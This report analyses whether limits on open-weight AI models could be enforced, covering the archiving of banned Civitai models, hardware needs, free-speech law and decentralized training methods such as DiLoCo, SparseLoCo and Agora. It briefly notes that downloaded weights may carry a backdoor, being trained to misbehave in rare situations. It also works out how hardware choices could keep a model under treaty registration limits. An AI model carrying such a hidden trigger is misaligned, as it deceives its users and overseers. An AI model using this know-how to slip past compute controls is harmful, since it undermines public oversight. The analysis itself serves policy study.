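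In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models. Users had already begun to organize an archive, and by the time 404 Media published *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. They gave the files generic names and built a separate website for finding them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some of the models stayed up on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

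The archive, or a site much like it, was still in use in early 2026, more than eight months after the ban. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected the model links that users of one 4chan board posted between late January and early March 2026. Of the 1,451 models that publishers described as sexually explicit, 98.7% were on a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63.0% of the models on that site at least once, yet all of them could still be downloaded.

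The 63% describes only models that survived, so it is not a survival rate. Nobody knows how many of Civitai's 50,000 deleted models have disappeared. At least a tenth probably remained public, since 5,000 were on Hugging Face, and others may have been on different sites or private disks. The audience probably shrank far more than the collection did, since Civitai had millions of visitors and the archivists' chat channel had hundreds of members. The ban seems to have made casual users much less likely to come across these models, but it doesn't seem to have stopped anyone who looked for them.

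### Copying a model and running it

Civitai's adapters are small, and the image models they modify run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. By contrast, a person can easily store a large language model without being able to use it.

A model with 1 trillion parameters, quantized to 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second can send the file in about 18.5 hours. The uploader has to do this only once, and a disk large enough to hold the file is cheap.

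Running the model takes at least 500 gigabytes of fast memory for the weights, plus some for the text in progress. The computer reads a large part of the weights for every word it produces, so reading them from an ordinary disk would make the model too slow to be useful. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need seven chips. In practice, an operator would use a standard eight-chip server, which cost about $250,000 in 2025.

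| Model | File size | Upload at 60 Mbps | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu, largest leaked version | 49 GB | 1.8 hours | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65 GB | 2.4 hours | 1 |
| Example with 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 18.5 hours | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 58 hours | 20 |

Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so volunteers cannot shrink it much further without damaging it. Twenty H100s could hold it, but the MIRI agreement requires registration above 16 chips. Whether K3 fits under that limit depends partly on the type of chip. The newer H200 computes no faster than the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve H200s could hold K3 without requiring registration.

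The price of a server also overstates the barrier to running a large model. In 2025 enthusiasts ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with 1 trillion parameters, on two linked Apple desktop computers that cost about $10,000 each. It ran slowly, but fast enough for one person. Training compute is a poor guide to how hard a model is to run. For example, gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much training compute as the MIRI agreement would allow, but it fits on a single chip.

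### Whether a ban would end use or hide it

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a government can enforce a ban on dangerous open models well enough to make it worthwhile. Users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these. Surviving copies would move to the dark web, where ordinary companies would not look for them. MacCarthy accepts that some people would break the law, but replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws too.

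This is mostly argument by analogy, and MacCarthy overstates how hard the weights would be to find, since LLaMA spread without a hosting site or a cloud company. But the claim about business use is convincing. A bank or a software firm has auditors, insurers and customers who ask which model it uses, and it would gain little from an illegal one when legal ones are nearly as good. The case is stronger for the largest models, which need so much memory that most people can use one like K3 only through a company that runs it for them. The best direct evidence is Civitai, the largest American site of its kind, which deleted tens of thousands of models under pressure from payment processors that had no power to search a computer.

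Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects restriction to backfire if governments offer no supervised alternative. People would pass models around through informal channels, or turn to foreign cloud services and to suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger would stay about the same. Gomes adds that countries without large computing clusters depend on open weights to run their own AI, so they have a strong reason to ignore a ban.

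The evidence for this comes from related subjects. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That case shows how people respond to a hardware shortage, but chips are much harder to copy than files. Gomes also cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those tools were public hosted services, whose operators can see every request, and an organization could be counted in the 69% because of a single employee. The survey is good evidence that people break workplace rules, but it is little help in estimating how many would run an illegal model at home.

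The argument that a ban reduces visibility has a further problem. Nobody can centrally monitor a downloaded model even when it is legal, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out. A government that bans a model loses sight of download counts, public discussion and the hosted services that used to offer it, all of which are useful to researchers and regulators. But these never showed what people typed into a model on their own computers.

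Gomes's argument is stronger for small models, which people can run without a cloud company. A few people who have a working model can also serve many who don't. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, most people who asked for images lacked the skill to make them, and a small group of regulars filled the requests. The most prolific posted 780 items. A ban that stopped 95% of people from running a model might therefore prevent much less than 95% of the harm.

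MacCarthy and Gomes agree that foreign services are the main gap. A company in a non-party state could run a banned model on its own servers and sell online access to users anywhere. MacCarthy would close the gap by cooperating with China. Gomes would rather leave the weights in circulation and build checks into new chips so that the hardware could report large workloads, although older chips without these checks would keep working for years.

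No major government has yet banned possession of a published language model, so there is no direct evidence of how well a ban would work. A ban backed by the main hosting countries would most likely end most business use and most use of the largest models, but would barely affect determined individuals using models that fit on one or two chips. That might be enough for a model whose main risk comes from mass use, but it would not be enough for one that could help a single person make a biological weapon.

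### Weights and free speech in the United States

A release limit would also have to survive in American courts, because a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, let alone whether model weights are. In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, the appeals judges did not extend their protection of source code to object code, the translated version that only machines use.

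Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think weights are closer to object code. (Scher is also the lead author of the MIRI agreement.) The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Weights instruct a machine, and a government that restricts them is concerned with what the machine can do. Courts have upheld restrictions on software for that reason, including restrictions on tools for breaking copy protection.

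The best reply is that a language model's function is itself expressive. Mark and Scher acknowledge this objection, and they expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, goes further and argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. Barthold writes about output, but if output is protected, a ban on weights starts to look like a ban on printing presses. In 1965 the Supreme Court also upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, which would help someone who wanted to download a Chinese model. Researchers publish weights as scientific results and take them apart to study how models work, so weights do communicate at least something to people. If weights are speech, a rule that made publishers identify themselves would also be suspect, because the Court has protected anonymous pamphlets since 1960.

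Judges may decide case by case whether publishing weights is protected speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to distribute designs for 3D-printed guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. A laboratory that published weights with a research paper would have a better case than an anonymous account that posted only the weights.

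Even if weights are speech, the government could probably license their release. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system that has clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and that makes the government justify each refusal. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends such protections whether or not weights are speech. A flat ban would be legally riskier. To stop a publication in advance, the government normally has to show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and many models above 10^24 FLOP are plainly harmless. The government's lawyers would answer that a compute threshold applies regardless of a model's content, and courts are more lenient with such rules.

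In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The same could easily happen with weights, regardless of the law, because a court order against one publisher does little once someone else has posted the file. A cap on training avoids most of these problems because it regulates the use of chips.

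### What anonymity costs a project

Users of an anonymous model cannot easily tell what they have downloaded. Some older file formats can run hidden code when opened. Newer formats prevent this but do not protect against a model trained to misbehave in rare situations. Matching hashes show that two copies are the same, but the original could still be malicious. Bitcoin's inventor won trust under a pseudonym, but other programmers could read the code line by line, which nobody can do with weights. LLaMA's users trusted the leaked files largely because Meta had made them, and doubts about Miqu lasted until Mistral vouched for it.

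Anonymity also makes it harder to raise money. Investors want a company they can own shares in, grant-makers want a named recipient, and cloud providers want to know who is paying. Donors can give to a pseudonym, but they have no recourse if it disappears. Researchers would also give up the credit their careers depend on. Some would accept that for a cause, as some writers of illegal pamphlets have, but it would be hard to recruit a team of fifty on those terms.

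An anonymous publisher also risks exposure again with each new version. Ordinary open-model developers fix faults, answer questions and release a better version every few months. Miqu Dev released only quantized files, and no improved version followed. Volunteers converted the files back to a 16-bit format but could not restore the precision lost in quantization.

These costs matter less for keeping an existing model available, which needs only people willing to store it. Volunteers could also keep improving weights that were already public. But a new base model requires a large training run. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about three weeks, while the person who posted the link to 4chan needed only a copy of the result. If a treaty stopped such training runs, anonymous uploaders could keep the old models in circulation for decades, but they would have no new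 base models to release unless someone found another way to train them.

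## How a model is trained over the internet

Community training could supply new base models without a large data centre. A thousand graphics cards in a thousand homes have about as much raw computing power as the same cards in one building, but the connections between them are much slower. Machines in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second, while a typical home connection uploads 60 megabits, or 7.5 megabytes, per second. Researchers have found several ways to train with less communication, but most of them need more computing power or lower the quality of the model.

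### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train large models with data parallelism. Each node holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of a batch of text at each step. The node measures the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts the text less accurately. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. The nodes average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical.

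A gradient has one value for every parameter, so it is as large as the model, and the nodes have to exchange it at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, includes a calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. The usual way of averaging gradients moves about twice the model's size over each node's connection. At 32 bits per value and 60 megabits per second (Mbps), one update would take more than 8 days:

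2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds

The whole run would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data. Recruiting more volunteers would not help, because each would still have to send the full gradient. If the nodes could spend ten minutes on each exchange, they could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters this way.

Ordinary data parallelism also makes every node wait for the slowest one, and a single crash can stop the run. This is a problem even in a data centre. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Volunteers' computers would drop out far more often.

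### DiLoCo: synchronizing less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let each node train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. One round has five steps:

1. Each of R nodes copies the shared model, θ, and takes its own portion of the training text.
2. It trains its copy for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, without contacting anyone.
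3. It subtracts its new parameters, θᵣ, from the ones it started with. The difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R) ÷ R.
5. They update the shared model, θ ← θ − α × Δ, where α sets the size of the step, and start the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and two nodes finish with 0.44 and 0.48. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. With α set to 1, the new shared value is 0.46, halfway between the nodes' results. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' updates into the current one. In later tests reported in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), removing momentum raised the final loss substantially, from 2.76 to 2.87.

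Douillard and colleagues tested eight nodes that synchronized every 500 steps, starting from a model with 150 million parameters that had already had some conventional training. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02. Conventional training with the same computing power and data reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The method worked about as well when each node trained on a different kind of text. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

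A 500-fold saving is still not enough to train a large model on home connections, because it would only reduce Epoch's 5,000 years to about ten. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with data-centre chips at each site. Even if the sites synchronized only every 300 steps, each would need 1.7 gigabits per second, 28 times the upload speed of a typical home, to spend half its time computing. Volunteers would have to make each message smaller as well as synchronize less often.

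### SparseLoCo: sending smaller updates

Sarfi and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Covenant AI, developed SparseLoCo for this purpose. Nodes still train alone for H steps, but they send only a small, rounded part of each pseudo-gradient and save the rest for later. After its local training, each node r does the following:

1. aᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ. The node adds its new pseudo-gradient to eᵣ, a store of changes it has not yet sent. The factor β, usually 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly.
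2. sᵣ = Q(Top-k(aᵣ)). It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 values and keeps the k largest in each block, ignoring their signs. Q then rounds the values it has kept.
3. eᵣ ← aᵣ − sᵣ. It puts everything it did not send, including the rounding error, back into the store.
4. θ ← θ − α × (s₁ + … + s_R) ÷ R. All nodes average the compressed updates and apply them to the shared model.

Rounding to two bits per value means a node can send only four levels, along with a short table of what they stand for. Error feedback, which saves whatever a round leaves out, keeps small but persistent changes from disappearing. Suppose one parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.9 in every round, another's is 0.3, and the node may send only one of them each round. It sends the larger for three rounds while the smaller builds up to 0.3, 0.59 and 0.86. In the fourth round, the smaller reaches 1.11, so the node sends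 that instead.

In a test with a 512-million-parameter model and eight nodes that synchronized every 15 steps, SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the values and reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for conventional training and 2.76 for DiLoCo. Each SparseLoCo message was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo with 8-bit values. Choosing the same number of values at random raised the loss to 2.98, so it matters which values a node sends. Using two bits per value worked as well as using 32, but using one bit raised the loss to 4.79.

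Surprisingly, this method beat DiLoCo despite discarding so much. Sarfi and colleagues think the store of unsent changes serves the same purpose as momentum, because it also carries earlier updates forward. They got poor results when they kept DiLoCo's usual momentum and sent only the largest values.

#### The traffic of Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on up to 20 nodes at a time. Each node sent 64 values from every block of 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus the 12 bits needed to identify its position among the 4,096.

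64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

For 72 billion parameters that comes to about 2 gigabytes, 146 times less than with 32-bit values. A home connection at 60 Mbps could upload it in 4.4 minutes. The uncompressed pseudo-gradient would be 288 gigabytes and take almost 11 hours. Covenant's nodes trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so the shorter upload would noticeably slow training without making it impractical.

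Downloads are a bigger problem. Each node uploaded its file to cloud storage, and every other node had to download it. With 20 nodes, each one downloads 19 files per round, or about 37 gigabytes, which takes 10 minutes at 500 Mbps and 25 minutes at 200 Mbps. With 100 nodes, it would be almost 200 gigabytes. A server could average the updates first and send every node a single file, but that file would still be much larger than one node's upload because the nodes choose different parameters to update.

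Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, on connections that never exceeded 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down, and that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the messages, since the upload alone should take 2.4 minutes at 110 Mbps and the downloads would take longer. But even if communication took 12 or 13 minutes per round, the nodes would have spent most of their time training.

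### Training while updates are in transit

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, the chips sit idle while nodes exchange updates. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to avoid this. Nodes divide the model into groups of layers and synchronize one group at a time. With two groups and H set to 100, they might send one group at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. They also keep training while the data travels, then blend the average into their own parameters when it arrives a few steps later. The third change is to send each value with only 4 bits.

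Splitting the model reduces the peak demand on a connection but not the total amount of data sent. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips busy 95% of the time with connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second to do the same. This would greatly help a company with several data centres, but even 1 gigabit per second is about 17 times a typical home upload speed. The training experiments used only two copies of the model.

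Streaming can be combined with SparseLoCo, at least on a small scale. Sarfi and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train a model with 1 billion parameters on eight nodes, with and without streaming. The loss was the same, and streaming cut the largest single transfer from 35 megabytes to 12.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2026, goes further by no longer requiring nodes to train in step. Each node sends parts of its model to a central synchronizer when it is ready. Once enough nodes have reported, the synchronizer waits briefly for others and then updates the shared model, giving more weight to nodes that have processed more text. A slow or broken node therefore doesn't hold up the rest. Google designed the method for data centres where chips fail, but volunteers' computers are even less reliable. A community using it would need someone to run the synchronizer.

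### Splitting the model among consumer graphics cards

Each node still needs as much memory when the messages are smaller. The standard optimizer stores two extra numbers for every parameter, so a model takes up 12 bytes per parameter during training if each number is 32 bits. For 72 billion parameters that is 864 gigabytes, not counting the memory used to process the text, while a gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Covenant-72B therefore required each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips.

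Pipeline parallelism avoids this by splitting the model's layers into stages, each on a different node. The first node runs the text through its layers and passes the result to a node with the next stage. A node at the end of the pipeline calculates the loss, and the corrections travel back through the stages. Each node needs only enough memory for its own stage.

Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, works this way. Avraham and colleagues used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters and 32 layers split into seven stages. Programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, carry each piece of text from one stage to the next. Several nodes hold copies of the same stage, and the trainers send more work to the faster nodes and skip any that have failed.

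#### Compressing the signals between stages

Pluralis-8B represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of results at each boundary between stages. Sending that at 200 Mbps would take more than 3 seconds, while a contributor's card typically needed about 0.3 seconds to process the passage.

Pluralis reduced the signal a hundredfold by changing the model itself. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. Pluralis designed the layers so that everything they add is a mixture of the same 51 or so patterns, each 5,120 numbers long. A node sends only the amount of each pattern, and the receiving node can rebuild the full signal exactly. (Both nodes already have a fixed part of the signal, so it isn't sent.) This design restricts what each layer can contribute. Avraham and colleagues found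 no harm from the restriction in tests with about 1 billion parameters, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that it would be harmless in much larger models.

Nodes with the same stage also have to keep their copies alike. Every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time, so it takes 400 steps to cover the whole stage. The averaging runs in the background while each node keeps training, so the node adds the correction to its current parameters instead of overwriting them with an outdated average.

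#### Who could take part

Contributors to Pluralis-8B needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as an RTX 4090, and 80 gigabytes of RAM. They also needed a download speed of 200 Mbps and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a node might have to send and receive between 113 and 186 Mbps. Many people with suitable graphics cards would therefore have upload speeds that are too slow.

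Joining also took time. A new node downloaded an old copy of its stage, then spent 400 steps taking in the other nodes' averages before it did any useful work. At the run's usual speed of about 170,000 tokens per second, those 400 steps took five and a half hours. For another 100 steps the node processed text without influencing the shared parameters, so someone who lent a computer only overnight would have contributed very little.

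Pluralis-8B was only partly a community effort. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines, kept four nodes in each of the other stages, and let only its own nodes calculate the averages. Avraham and colleagues stress that no participant holds the complete model, and they see this as a way for contributors to keep a model's value among themselves. A network that used pipeline parallelism for that purpose would produce a closed model. In this run, though, Pluralis had nodes in every stage, so it could have assembled the pieces and published them.

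#### Efficiency and larger models

The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a conventional run of a similar model on H100s. This figure measures speed and does not account for any reduction in quality. The final model's loss was close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, but the comparison model had the same restricted layers and sparse averaging. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable volunteers did little damage, but not how much the compression reduced quality.

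Larger models should suit pipeline parallelism better. If a model represents each token with twice as many numbers, the data sent between stages doubles, but the computation in each layer roughly quadruples. Nodes then have twice as long to send each bit. This advantage shrinks if the model needs more stages, because every extra stage adds a trip across the internet. Avraham and colleagues have checked this arithmetic only up to 8.6 billion parameters.

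### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Post-training can be easier than pretraining to do over the internet. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same problem, often in mathematics or programming, and a program scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Most of the chips' time goes into writing answers, which nodes can do without communicating with each other.

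A project can therefore have a few well-connected nodes update the model while hundreds of others download it, write answers and send them back. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, which even a slow connection can upload almost instantly. Nodes that write answers also need much less memory than nodes that update the model, because they don't store gradients or the optimizer's numbers. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If the project quantizes it to 4 bits, it takes up 16 gigabytes, which is small enough for a gaming card.

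The updated model accounts for the heaviest traffic. A 64-gigabyte model takes 43 minutes to download at 200 Mbps. If every node had to wait for the latest version, most would be idle much of the time. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, nodes keep generating answers with an old version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. The nodes that update the model then learn from answers that the current version might not have produced, which makes training somewhat less reliable if the delay is too long.

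INTELLECT-2, from the company Prime Intellect, used more than 800 nodes to write answers for a model with 32 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. The nodes that updated the model discarded any group of answers that had all scored the same, since the model could learn nothing from it. This shifted even more work to the volunteers, who supplied four times as much computing power as the updating nodes. But the project needed an existing base model, which a large Chinese company had published. Reinforcement learning on old weights would also be subject to the MIRI agreement's lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

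### What the savings cost

When nodes train alone, their models drift apart, and averaging very different models gives a worse result than averaging similar ones. With eight nodes and a 512-million-parameter model, Sarfi and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 when nodes synchronized every 15 steps to 2.81 at every 50 steps and 2.87 at every 100. Missed exchanges have a similar effect. In Pluralis's smaller tests, training began to degrade when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in averaging, but it recovered once the failing nodes were gone.

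Compression adds its own error, and combining it with less frequent synchronization does not simply multiply the savings. SparseLoCo nodes that synchronized every 15 steps got the best results by sending 3% of their values. At 100 steps the best share was 25%, and at 250 steps, in a longer run, it was 50%. The amount of data per training step was about the same in all three cases. A project that waits longer between exchanges therefore has to send more each time or accept a worse model. Covenant-72B sent 1.6% every 30 steps, so if the pattern holds for large models, it gave up some quality to reduce traffic.

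#### Loss from many copies

Adding nodes increases computing power, but each new copy of the model makes the average less effective. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight copies, using the same total amount of text. With eight copies, a model with 35 million parameters had a loss 3.9% higher than in conventional training, but one with 2.4 billion had a loss only 1.1% higher. With two copies, their larger models did slightly better than conventionally trained ones.

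Epoch AI interprets these experiments as showing that a run with eight nodes needs 1.5 times as much FLOP to match conventional training. Extending the trend to 10,000 nodes raises this to six times as much, assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the FLOP needed by another 1.5. At that rate, a community run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained conventionally at the MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

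The penalty could be smaller for large models. Charles and colleagues found that loss is roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.095, and in their experiments compute grew with the square of model size. By that conversion, using eight copies was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 2.2 for the smallest model and only about 1.25 for the largest.

Other results are less favourable. When Sarfi and colleagues increased the number of SparseLoCo nodes from 8 to 32, the best loss rose from 2.70 to 2.77 with exchanges every 15 steps, and from 2.78 to 2.88 with exchanges every 50. Conventional training stayed at 2.69. The same rough conversion gives a penalty at 32 nodes of almost twofold in the first case and about fourfold in the second, while Epoch's trend predicts twofold. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 nodes to 64 used eight times as much computing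 power but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. All of these models were small, and the penalty seems to be largest for small models. Still, the sixfold penalty at 10,000 nodes is a guess, extrapolated more than a thousandfold from the experiments behind it.

In a pipeline, many machines share one copy of the model, so a community with 10,000 computers could need fewer than 10,000 copies. Pluralis-8B had about 15 copies of each middle stage, with around 60 contributors connected at a time. Longer pipelines could reduce the number of copies further, but each piece of text would make more trips across the internet.

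#### Combinations that remain untested

| Method | What it reduces | Scale of test | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | Frequency of exchanges | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Peak traffic and waiting | Up to 4 billion | 2 |
| SparseLoCo | Size of each update | 72 billion | Up to 20 |
| SparseLoCo with streaming | Size of updates and peak traffic | 1 billion | 8 |
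| Compressed pipeline with sparse averaging | Memory per node and traffic between layers | 8.6 billion | About 15 per middle stage |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning | Traffic among most nodes | 32 billion, post-training only | More than 800 nodes writing answers |

Volunteers with gaming cards would need to combine several of these methods to train a very large model. Covenant-72B sent small updates but required data-centre servers, while Pluralis-8B ran on consumer cards but was much smaller. Neither run combined SparseLoCo with a compressed pipeline. The pretraining tests all used fewer than 100 copies of a model, so there is little evidence about how the errors from delay, compression and averaging would add up across thousands of copies.

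Epoch AI is nevertheless optimistic that bandwidth will not be the main limit. Its baseline is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained with DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would in theory allow a model eight times as large and a run with 64 times as much compute. That estimate seems too high, because nodes also have to send the positions of those values. The simplest way to do so is to add one bit per parameter, which doubles the size of the message and reduces the gain to a model four times as large and a run with 16 times as much compute. Overlapping training with communication could, on Epoch's figures, allow another fourfold increase in compute. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the more cautious estimate is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, if the methods work as well together as they do separately.

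## What community training runs have produced

The largest community run so far, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the cautious estimate for what existing methods could support. Earlier efforts were far smaller. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes a Bengali language model that 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 outside collaborators trained on cheap or free hardware. The model had only 17 million parameters, but it outperformed two specialized Bengali models and came close to a 560-million-parameter model trained on 500 data-centre chips.

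*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early volunteer run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken more than three months on a standard eight-chip server. The organizers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed that everyone's calculations were correct.

Since late 2024, start-ups have organized the main runs:

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
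|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Date | October–November 2024 | Published May 2025 | 2025 | Published 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | Post-training only | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | At most about 4 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
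| Participants | 30 sponsors, up to 14 nodes at a time | More than 800 nodes | — | At least 70, up to 20 nodes at a time | 330 nodes, about 60 at a time |
| Hardware | Servers with eight H100s | Consumer cards to H100 servers, plus a company cluster | — | Servers with at least eight B200s | Consumer and professional cards, plus company machines |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with suitable hardware | Approved participants | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with suitable hardware, up to a cap |
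| Result | 32.7 on MMLU | Slight gain over its starting model | 24.2 on MMLU | 67.1 on MMLU | Training loss of 2.41 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The scores in the table come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all three models under the same conditions. No larger community pretraining run appears to have finished by December 2026. None of these runs exceeded the MIRI agreement's caps, but all four pretraining runs were large enough to need inspectors' approval.

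### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in up to eight data centres on three continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run that began with 4 nodes and grew to 14, or 112 H100 chips. The sponsors included AI companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, and many individuals whom the report identifies only by online pseudonyms. Whenever a new node joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. At one point 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together, and the team restarted from a saved copy.

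In the team's own tests, with worked examples in the prompt, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU. Meta's original LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 with 13 billion. Post-training raised INTELLECT-1's score to 49.9, but it used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model that Meta trained in a data centre.

Consilience 40B used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet it did worse on all seven of Lidin and colleagues' tests. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing. The training text may explain part of this. More than half of INTELLECT-1's text came from web pages selected for educational value, while Consilience's was general web text and code. The tested version also came from the project's first run, and Nous Research was still training the model.

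### Covenant-72B

Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join Covenant AI's run. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so eight of them have the computing power of about 18 H100s. A single participant's server would have exceeded the registration limit in the MIRI agreement.

On average, 24 nodes submitted an update in each round and the system accepted 17. The run took about 6,190 rounds, or three months at 21 minutes each. Fewer people took part than Lidin and colleagues had expected, so they extended the training schedule. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, they made the updates to the shared model smaller so that it would improve again.

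For the last 14 billion tokens, Covenant-72B's training switched from ordinary web text to a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This mixture made up just over 1% of the training text but raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Without it, the model would have scored below Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
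| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
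| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

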